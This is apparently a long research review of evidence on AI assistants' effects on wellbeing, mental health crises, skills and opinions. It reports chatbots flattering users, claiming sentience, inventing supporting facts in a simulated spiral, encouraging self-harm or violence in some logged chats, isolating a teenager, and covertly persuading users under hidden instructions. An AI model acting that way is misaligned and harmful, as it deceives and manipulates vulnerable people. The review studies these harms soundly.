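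Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They found it in 23% of participants, but that figure means little by itself, since random changes in the two ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible combinations. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When people also used the warm AI for personal conversations, it was one more for every 11. These are trends in questionnaire answers over a month, not diagnoses of dependence.

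Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and excessive warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same scale and found that the median model of 2025 was slightly below that level.

Further results from the trial by Fang and colleagues are consistent with these findings. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whom the 981 participants would want to talk to about personal issues. Participants answered separately about AI and about people, so they could choose both.

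| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After four weeks | Would choose a person, before | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Because participants were randomly assigned topics, the difference between the personal and impersonal groups is good evidence that personal conversations changed people's stated preferences. In the updated report, a month of these conversations had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising.

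### Who benefits?

Immediate relief is the best-supported benefit. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research in which, over the course of a week, people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. An hour of relief is worth having for someone who is lying awake and miserable, whether or not it changes their questionnaire score a month later.

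A chatbot built for one specific problem may help more. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that distress fell after one session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup, and that the reduction was sustained at a follow-up a week later. About 62% of users reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of a control group, and users rated it much higher for empathy. Because the control group only filled in surveys, the trial does not show whether a friend or a good workbook would have helped as much.

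Chatbots used for general companionship have done less well in trials. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the state of their relationships. After one week and after two, the chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect socially. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left their need for company unmet.

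People who want to confide in an AI seem to gain more from it than people who would rather have a human listener. In two experiments, 944 people with an emotional experience to share chose between an AI and a human stranger, and Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for a five-minute chat. Those who had wanted the AI and got it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who talked to a stranger. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI did not rate it as more empathic or enjoyable than a human listener, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's replies scored equally on an automated measure of empathy in both cases, so the difference lay in the participants' reactions.

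People who chose the AI did so mainly because they expected it to judge them less. Denton and colleagues likewise suggest that AI support may particularly help people who are anxious, or who live where seeking mental health care carries a stigma. They also describe people using an AI to rehearse a difficult conversation and then facing the real one with more confidence. In the research they reviewed, AI companions eased long-term loneliness among people who already had a moderate social network. If that holds up, the most isolated people are not the ones who benefit most clearly.

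Talking to a stranger also had a benefit, as participants came away thinking people much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02). Of these participants, 45.5% chose an AI for the next time, compared with 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI. Talking to either a person or an AI seems to make people more likely to choose the same again, and someone who turns to an AI out of fear of judgment may miss the experience that would have reduced the fear. The experiments did not include friends, partners or therapists, who are more usual alternatives to an AI than strangers are.

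### What might friends and family lose?

When two people talk, both of them get company. If a man who used to talk over his day with his wife spends ten minutes of that time with an AI companion each evening, she loses about 60 hours of his company in a year. He may feel as well as before, or better, in which case the harm would fall entirely on her.

Zhang and colleagues make this argument and extend it to whole communities, where people rely on one another for support and trust. They asked users how much time they spent with other people but did not survey those people, so they did not test the argument. None of the trials described above asked participants' friends, partners or relatives how they were affected, so harm to them remains a plausible conjecture.

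Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. In it, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI and then answered questions about a particular person they would normally have turned to. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely than those who talked to a neutral one to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making this person understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). Both effects were stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. People reported these feelings and expectations right after one chat, and nobody checked whether they then talked to their friends.

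The three-week trial found no loss of time with others, which counts against rapid displacement. Time with an AI companion can also replace television or social media. A friend who has heard about the same bad boss for a year may welcome a break, and the remaining conversations could improve. Surveying both the user and the friend would show which of these happens. Ibrahim and colleagues already asked participants to name a confidant, so a future trial could ask permission to contact that person.

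### How far can results from a few weeks be stretched?

The average effects in these trials are small, and how people felt during a conversation poorly predicted how they fared later. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the others, session after session, but their emotional well-being did not differ at the end. Kirk and colleagues found the same with warm AI.

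Nobody has run a trial that lasts for years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of controlled studies that ran for three to twelve weeks. The participants knew that researchers were recording their conversations, and they talked on a schedule, so they may have behaved differently from people who open an app because they want to.

Extending the trends in a straight line gives absurd results. If sycophantic AI reduced social satisfaction by another 0.19 points every three weeks, the loss would exceed three points on a seven-point scale within a year. Some effects seem to level off. The shift towards AI advice appeared early in the three-week trial and then persisted, and Kirk's participants had decided after about a week how much they saw the AI as a friend. Sadness at the end of conversations was still rising in the fourth week, mostly because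 people were about to lose their daily access. Customers of a commercial assistant may keep their access for years, and no trial has followed their attachment for that long.

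## How often are users severely harmed, and is the assistant the cause?

Trials that last a few weeks can measure small changes in mood, but they have too few participants to detect rare harms such as suicide or psychotic breakdown. Kirk and colleagues gave 2,028 people a chatbot for four weeks. If chatbots caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000 over that time, a trial of that size would have about an 82% chance of including none. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 breakdowns.

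Evidence on these outcomes comes instead from companies' counts of worrying conversations, the chat logs of people who came to harm, simulations, and court cases. Much of it concerns psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions (beliefs that contrary evidence does not change).

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. The percentages below are OpenAI's. Each is followed by two numbers of people, the first based on the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported that month and the second on the 1.2 billion of September 2026.

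| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million | People, at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the second group at more than 1.35 million, based on 900 million users. The figures in the last column hold only if the shares have not changed since 2025, although both the models and the users have changed since then. The rows also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

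OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, having outside mental health experts review its definitions, and using a system to flag matching conversations. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved.

We can't tell from a weekly share how many people are affected in a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be 29 million. OpenAI could work out the yearly total from its account records, but it has published only the weekly share.

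The estimates count signs in conversations, not harm that ChatGPT caused. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years might tell ChatGPT that his neighbours can hear his thoughts. A woman might develop her first delusion over weeks of talking to it. Each would count once towards the 0.07%. The system can also miss people who hide their distress, or whose delusion reads like an ordinary question about physics. The number of people harmed could therefore be far below OpenAI's estimate or, less probably, above it.

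### The problem of false alarms

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags people who don't have it. Suppose that 0.07% of users really are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that a detector catches every one of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users there would be

- 700 people in crisis, all flagged
- 999,300 × 1% ≈ 9,993 people not in crisis, but flagged anyway.

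There are about 14 false flags for each true one. Counting every flag as a user in crisis would put the share of users in crisis at 1.07%, 15 times the real figure.

OpenAI's detector must raise false alarms far less often than this, or its estimate could not have been as low as 0.07%. But the company acknowledged the problem in a footnote, where it said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. To correct for both kinds of error, a researcher would use

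true share = flagged share × precision / recall,

where precision is the fraction of flags that are right and recall is the fraction of real cases that the detector catches. If the flagged share is 0.07%, precision is 30% and recall is 90%, the true share is about 0.02%. If precision is 90% and recall is 30%, it is 0.21%. OpenAI published neither number, and it did not say whether it had made the correction.

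A much smaller study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how often such flags are wrong. A Google model searched the chats of 19 people for suicidal and violent thoughts, and two researchers read every message it flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. These people had reported harm, so real cases should be relatively common in their chats. In ordinary conversations, a larger share of the model's flags would probably be wrong.

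### Cause, aggravation, coincidence or relief?

An assistant could cause a crisis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen one that had already begun. It could also be used throughout a crisis without affecting it, or help the person through it. Assistants have more than a billion users, so all four probably happen.

Eugene Torres, an accountant, is often cited as an example of severe harm. He had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. According to reporting summarised in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The advice was dangerous, but it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed, because ketamine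 can distort perception and he was apparently already taking it.

Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, had no such history either. Fortune (2025) reported that he spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while talking to ChatGPT and broke free with help from Google's Gemini. ChatGPT seems to have made him worse. A clean medical history makes an outside cause more likely but doesn't prove one, because everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode.

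Doctors can miss the connection too. The Observer reported on a British man, Jim, who was sectioned under the Mental Health Act in April 2025. His doctors now believe that his extended chatbot use brought on a psychotic episode, but nobody linked the two for months. Any early count would miss cases like his. Now that the idea of chatbot-induced psychosis is well known, doctors may also blame a chatbot that played no part.

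Many people turn to an assistant because they are already unwell. Michigan Public cites a survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Its story is about a woman who told only ChatGPT how much she was suffering before she died. Without ChatGPT, she might have told a friend or no one at all.

There is also good evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms, though it comes from a purpose-built product. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell more among those who used a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list.

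With this many users, some will die by suicide after using an assistant purely by coincidence. Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. About 120,000 would die each year, or 2,300 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 1,200 more or fewer deaths a year. News stories and lawsuits would look much the same in either case, because the public learns of deaths that follow terrible conversations but not of suicides that good conversations prevented.

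Lists of cases cannot show how often users are harmed. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. These cases are enough to show that the problem exists and deserves investigation. But the list is surely incomplete, and nobody has checked how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

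### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues' study is the closest look so far at how these conversations unfold. They recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of them through the Human Line Project, and obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and used the Google model to apply them to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human readers on 78% of the 560 labels checked.

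Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

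The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. After suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, they discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, a third in one place and 17% in another. Even the lower figure is alarming, but all these percentages come from a small number of messages by at most 19 people, so a few bad conversations could shift them substantially.

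The study has no comparison group. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 showed delusions because of how the sample was chosen. They also didn't label the chats of people who had used the same models without trouble. Some of what they counted as sycophancy, such as summing up what the user has just said, is also common in ordinary conversations. Romance and long conversations are linked, but either could lead to the other, since someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will want to keep talking. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and their sample is not representative.

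### A simulated spiral

Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could in principle lead even a perfectly logical person into a false belief. They built a mathematical model of a conversation and ran it 10,000 times for each setting.

In the model, a user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and begins by giving each answer a 50% chance. The true answer is yes. In each round:

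1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, and honestly. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
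4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Each report in favour of an answer multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, 12 more reports for the false answer than against it bring the odds to

1.5^12 ≈ 130 to 1,

which is just over 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

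This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were. The 50% figure applies only to a chatbot that always flatters and is free to invent facts. Such a chatbot gives the user no information about the world, so she becomes certain of whichever answer she leaned towards early on.

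Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. When the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can support it unless both facts point to the truth, which leaves

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

Warning the user helped more. A user who knew the chatbot might be flattering her, but not how often, spiralled much less. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she was still at significantly greater risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that she stopped believing it. Combining the warning with the restriction to true facts did not remove the risk either.

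A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and what might weaken it, but not how often spirals happen, because the researchers chose the numbers themselves, as they state. It also gives a reason not to assume that people who spiral are foolish. The researchers found that a user who began with more confidence in the truth spiralled less, and few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they have overturned modern physics. The simulated user also has no friends, doctor or second chatbot to consult, whereas Brooks consulted Gemini, which seems to be how he got out of his spiral.

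### What the lawsuits allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compared the complaints and found large identical passages, because the states had coordinated and shared lawyers. The eight suits are therefore closer to a single argument than to eight independent investigations.

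The states mainly allege that OpenAI told consumers, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They describe its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to increase engagement and build dependency. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from confiding in family or friends.

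Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that Florida sued over similar concerns in June, the same month that several states subpoenaed OpenAI about its users' safety. Oregon followed in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

Private suits began earlier. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. PolitiFact quotes court records in which he told ChatGPT that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side of him that Raine let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Seven more suits followed that November. On the day the eight states sued, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners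 filed another four, adding to a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have combined many of these suits into a single proceeding.

OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its safeguards and saying it continues to strengthen them. Open Magazine noted that the states' claims are allegations for the courts to consider. The Raine transcript is stronger evidence than a bare allegation, but only of what ChatGPT wrote, not of why Raine died.

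A court could find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, whereas a family suing for wrongful death has to connect the product to that particular death. A settlement would leave the cause undecided. Even if every family won, the verdicts would not show how many users are harmed, because the people who sue are not a random sample. The suits may prove most useful for the internal records that OpenAI has to hand over, which could include the precision and recall of its detector.

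### Who reads the worst conversations?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The lack of internal reports from that period is therefore not evidence that users were well.

By August 2025 OpenAI had a small team review conversations in which a user planned to harm others, and the reviewers could ban the account, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most*. It treated suicidal users differently. ChatGPT referred them to crisis lines, and OpenAI, citing their privacy, did not report them to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

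Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as a tiny group who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. One of them, Sarah, used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living. Arithmetic supports the claim that a small team could not cope. If OpenAI wanted a person to spend five minutes on each of the 1.8 million users a week who may show signs of suicidal planning, it would need

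1.8 million × 5 / 60 = 150,000 hours

of reading a week, or 3,750 people working full time. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that. Whether users would want it is another matter, since many confide in ChatGPT because no person is listening.

Reviewers also have to decide how to act on what they read. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it. Months later she became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

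The decision looks like a terrible mistake in hindsight, and may have been one, but false alarms are an even bigger problem here than with psychosis, because far fewer people commit a mass shooting than have a psychotic episode. If one in 10,000 users who describe such scenes went on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 9,999 people who were no danger for every attacker. A sensible threshold depends on how many of the users whom reviewers take seriously later turn violent, and OpenAI has not published that number. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone planning violence. A ban stops ChatGPT from helping the person, but OpenAI can then no longer see what they write.

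### Telling cause from coincidence

A comparison group would help most. Researchers could ask whether people with a first psychotic episode had used chatbots more than similar people without one. They could also apply Moore and colleagues' 28 labels to the long conversations of users who stayed well. If the chatbots flattered those users just as much, flattery alone would not explain why the 19 became ill, though it might still be dangerous for already vulnerable people.

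Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. If someone's delusion began before their first long conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot did not start it, though it may have made it worse. Heavy use that comes before a delusion doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. People in a manic episode often sleep little and may write for hours each night, so heavy use can be an early symptom that appears before anyone notices the illness. With dated chat logs, researchers could at least see whether the user or the chatbot first brought up the delusional idea.

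If assistants cause harm, people who use them more should generally suffer more of it. But distress, like loneliness, also leads to heavier use. Changes in use that have nothing to do with a user's state of mind would provide more convincing evidence. For example, when OpenAI raises or lowers the daily message limit on its free plan, many people talk to ChatGPT more or less for a reason unrelated to their health.

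Changes to a model could also help show whether it causes harm. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with a less flattering model in August 2025 and retired it in February 2026. If GPT-4o's flattery was causing psychotic episodes, there should have been fewer among its users afterwards. Detecting the drop would take a lot of data. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 100 ChatGPT users a month for a first psychotic episode. Chance alone could make two months differ by as many as 28 cases, so a real fall of 20% could go unnoticed. With 10,000 cases a month, chance differences would seldom exceed 280, so a fall of 3% would be detectable.

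OpenAI has so far reported how model changes affect ChatGPT's replies, but not how users fare. In October 2025, it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems by 65%. In a separate test, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another on which replies were undesirable only 71 to 77% of the time. For the later GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI deliberately built its tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the scores are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

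These are probably real improvements, and better replies are worth having even without proof that they save lives. But counting signs of crisis in chats before and after an update would not be enough for OpenAI to establish that users were better off. People confide more in a warm model than in a cold one, so if the update made the model colder, the count could fall because users had stopped talking about their distress. Hospital records and death certificates do not have this problem, but OpenAI does not hold them, and hospitals do not know which model their patients were using.

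## What does wide use do to skills, opinions and shared knowledge?

Nearly everyone who uses an AI assistant lets it do some of their thinking, including the majority who will never have a crisis. Over time this could change what people can do without help, what they believe, and how much they add to the knowledge others rely on.

### How can a useful tool weaken a skill?

People keep most skills by using them. A translator who corrects an assistant's drafts instead of writing her own finishes more letters but gets less practice at drafting. Psychologists call handing over mental work in this way cognitive offloading. According to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), it can leave students freer to explore, but it can also spare them the effort they would have learned from.

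A rough calculation shows why the loss is easy to miss. Suppose the translator's unaided skill starts at 100. Each month she forgets 5% of it, and a month of full practice restores 5 points, so it stays at 100. Then she hands four-fifths of her drafting to an assistant and regains only 1 point a month. After n months her skill is

20 + 80 × 0.95^n.

Her skill falls by about 1 point in the first week and stands at 63 after a year. Her output stays high throughout, so neither she nor her employer notices until she has to work alone. The numbers are invented, and a well-practised skill may fade much more slowly. But a week-long trial could easily miss a loss that matters after a year.

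### Students and programmers

Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. By the end of June 2026, a research repository at Stanford University held 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 of them gave strong evidence of cause and effect, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (AI Hub for Education, November 2026). Students mostly did better when AI explained material, guided their practice or commented on their work than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

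Some of the trials are very small. In one, 24 Canadian undergraduates wrote a program with either ChatGPT or ordinary online resources. Beginners with ChatGPT performed better, but those who had it write the complete solution often didn't understand the result. In another, 22 novice and intermediate programmers worked with either the coding assistant GitHub Copilot or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Copilot improved the first performance but not the second. Scores fell further among Copilot users, which is consistent with the tool raising their first scores without teaching them much.

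*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) lists a study by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, published by Anthropic, in which novice software engineers using AI developed less skill. It also lists a 2025 study in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it made them at least 20% faster. Today's coding tools are far better than those of early 2025, so the slowdown may well be gone. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason not to rely on people's own reports of what AI does for them.

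The most convincing field evidence comes from an online mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. Students could easily paste its text problems into a chatbot, but not its graph problems. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, where using AI was harder, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in students' ability or effort should have affected both kinds of problem, so it can't easily explain the gap.

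AI can also help people learn. In a trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar technical subject with generative AI knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. Students who mainly asked the AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mainly asked for essay drafts. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

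Evidence is mixed on whether students learn more when a chatbot gives hints instead of answers. Turkish high school students did better in an exam after practising with a chatbot tutor that gave hints than with a general chatbot. In a later American trial, college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that made them work through hints first.

Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, came to a more hopeful conclusion after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. He counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, so he also looked at the 14 studies he could confirm were preregistered and found that 9 were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set.

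The tally gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one, and it mostly covers uses that researchers or teachers designed. Deming himself thinks that most classrooms handle AI in the worst way, either accepting it without guidance or banning it without enforcing the ban. He describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on the supervised final. The final may have been harder, but a gap that large suggests many of the take-home marks reflected ChatGPT's ability.

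An official AI assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades in a trial at the University of Maryland, reported by Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The university planned to offer its own assistant to all 40,000 students. Jing Liu, a researcher there, randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official assistant rather than the effect of having any AI.

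Liu's other study followed 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar students who solved fewer, but they may have been keener. In the Stanford review, the longest follow-ups that showed a lasting gain came only about a week after the lesson, so it is still unknown whether AI makes students more or less capable over several years.

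### Experts who already have the skill

Endoscopists use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. The Hospitalist reported that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then chose at random which examinations would use it. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

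According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Chance decided which patients were examined with AI, so doctors could not have kept the easy patients for examinations without it. But the study compared two periods, so a change in the season or in the patients could account for some of the fall. The fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. This difference could also be chance, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do less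 well in the next three. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. An editorial on a later study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its results "a reassuring signal", so the question is still open.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists for a year after a North American hospital system introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. The software proposes a dose for each part of the body, which specialists review and adjust. Planning became 15% faster, measures of plan quality improved and staff felt more confident. After a few months, however, some began to worry. One said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers then added a display showing which colleague had decided what, when and why, to encourage staff to question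 the software's suggestions.

The 42 participants took part in interviews, workshops and sessions in which they thought aloud while working. This is good evidence that experienced staff noticed a change in how they worked, but finding out how much worse their plans would be without the software would take a test with it switched off. Both medical studies also concern specialised programs that doctors use for one task all day, so the effects may not apply to someone who asks ChatGPT for help a few times a week.

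Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few sailors miss navigating by the stars. If the software is always available and finds more adenomas than doctors do alone, patients gain even if doctors get worse at finding them without it. The loss matters when the software fails, or when someone has to notice that it is wrong.

The second case is more serious for a profession. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of medical novices, argues that AI can improve their work today while reducing the supply of experts, whom hospitals will still need to evaluate the AI. An employer saves money by giving junior staff's work to an assistant and can hope to hire experts trained elsewhere, but if every employer does this, there will be none to hire. Denton and colleagues see the same problem for users, who need expertise to judge an assistant's output but may lose it by relying on that output. Better AI may reduce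 the need for human checking, but that would make people more dependent on it.

People who don't use AI can be affected too. In one trial in the Stanford review, Turkish teachers received an AI tool and used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI. Test scores did not fall overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers.

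### Can an assistant change opinions without anyone noticing?

Forming an opinion also takes practice in weighing claims and checking their sources. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people less likely to believe the false news stories they discussed, but did not give them a lasting ability to spot false news themselves.

Many people fear that a company will quietly instruct its assistant to promote a view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

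For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
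|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (d) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Margin of error on that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words on basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The one-point shift could easily be due to chance. The effect on the broader attitude scale was barely statistically significant, in a test for movement in the intended direction only. Weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no clear sign of the gradual build-up that would be expected if the influence were slow.

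The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But the lack of opportunities explains only part of the gap between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. Adjusting for users who never saw the argument doubles the covert chatbot's effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings saw the argument more than twice as often but did not change their minds any more. A passing mention in a chat about something else is probably just a weak form of persuasion.

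The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 in three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, more than six times the covert effect.

Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to call their chatbot biased and to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers, and stronger attempts at persuasion would be easier to detect.

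The experiment is strong evidence against the fear that a company could add a line to its assistant's instructions and gradually convert users on a subject they seldom discuss. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of influence. The researchers kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. Their chatbot always argued against the user's view, whereas ordinary assistants tend to agree with users, which could harden opinions instead of changing them. A user who asks directly about a policy has also already started the kind of conversation in which persuasion works. In one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that the paper cites, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. People also choose to ask about products, so the result offers little reassurance about commercial persuasion.

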